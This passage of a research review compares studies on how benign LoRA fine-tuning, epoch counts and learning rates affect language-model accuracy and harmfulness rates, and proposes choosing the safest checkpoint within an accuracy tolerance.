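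The group also varied the number of epochs for one dataset, PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. One epoch raised accuracy from 69.9% to 81.2%, and further epochs generally raised it more while harmfulness stayed about the same. The learning rate was low for LoRA, so the result may not hold for stronger training.

Eiras and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy from 19.1% to 30.0% in one epoch of about 230 steps. In the other 2024 study, Lyu and colleagues reached 33.4% with six epochs at five times the learning rate. If the two tests of accuracy are comparable, the single epoch at the lower rate achieved most of the gain. It is less clear that the shorter training was safer, because the six-epoch model also scored close to 0% on AdvBench with the plain chat template. The six-epoch model's failures appeared on DirectHarm4, which Eiras and colleagues did not use.

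Eiras and colleagues conclude that developers without bad intentions are unlikely to produce a harmful model by training on such tasks. They contrast their 0% with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues found for Alpaca and Dolly, but those rates came from a different list of requests. The 2023 Alpaca model's rate on AdvBench was only 5.2%, so the real difference is smaller.

### A fixed amount or a target

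Training for a fixed amount, such as one epoch, takes little compute and is easy to repeat. It also works for datasets like Dolly that have no agreed test of success. When two models get the same data, settings and amount of training, a researcher can attribute the difference in their results to the models.

Different models need different amounts of training to reach a useful result, though. Before any training, Llama-3.2-1B answered 19.3% of the ARC questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 86.4%. One epoch may leave the small model only partly trained, yet be more than a developer would give the large one. If models are least safe after one or two epochs, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally found, a one-epoch test would overstate the harm in the model that a developer eventually deploys. In the 2024 GSM8K runs, such a test would have understated the harm.

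Choosing the number of epochs by accuracy can still miss the best model, because when the last of five epochs gives the best result, a later one may do better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed, although a developer searching for the best model would probably vary it. Their results with SafeLoRA suggest that the rate was too high for some models. SafeLoRA adjusts a finished LoRA update, layer by layer, to bring it closer to the difference between a model's unaligned and aligned versions. On GSM8K, this raised the best accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 72.8% to 79.1% and that of Qwen3-8B from 76.8% to 81.6%. Ordinary training had apparently changed both models more than was best for the task.

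Small differences in accuracy can also decide which model counts as the best. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version scored 69.9% and had a harmfulness rate of 6.7%, while the safest version scored 67.7% and had a rate of 3.3%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick the first version, but the two may be equally good at the task, because with 1,500 test questions the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about ±3.3 points.

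A developer could instead set a tolerance and choose the safest checkpoint among those that are nearly as accurate as the best:

choose the epoch e with the lowest h(e), among those where a(e) ≥ a_max − δ

Here a(e) is accuracy after epoch e, h(e) is the harmfulness rate and a_max is the highest accuracy in the run. The tolerance δ could be the standard error of the accuracy test, about 1.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The developer would then need new requests to measure the chosen model's safety, because they used the original ones to select it.

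Researchers have not settled on either approach, or even on common datasets. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) reviewed 24 recent methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared. The review includes work on deliberately harmful data and compares datasets rather than training lengths, but it shows how rarely results can be compared directly.

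Hossain and colleagues built a toolkit with common datasets and safety tests to make comparisons easier. But each method has its own training settings for each dataset, so the amount of training can still vary.
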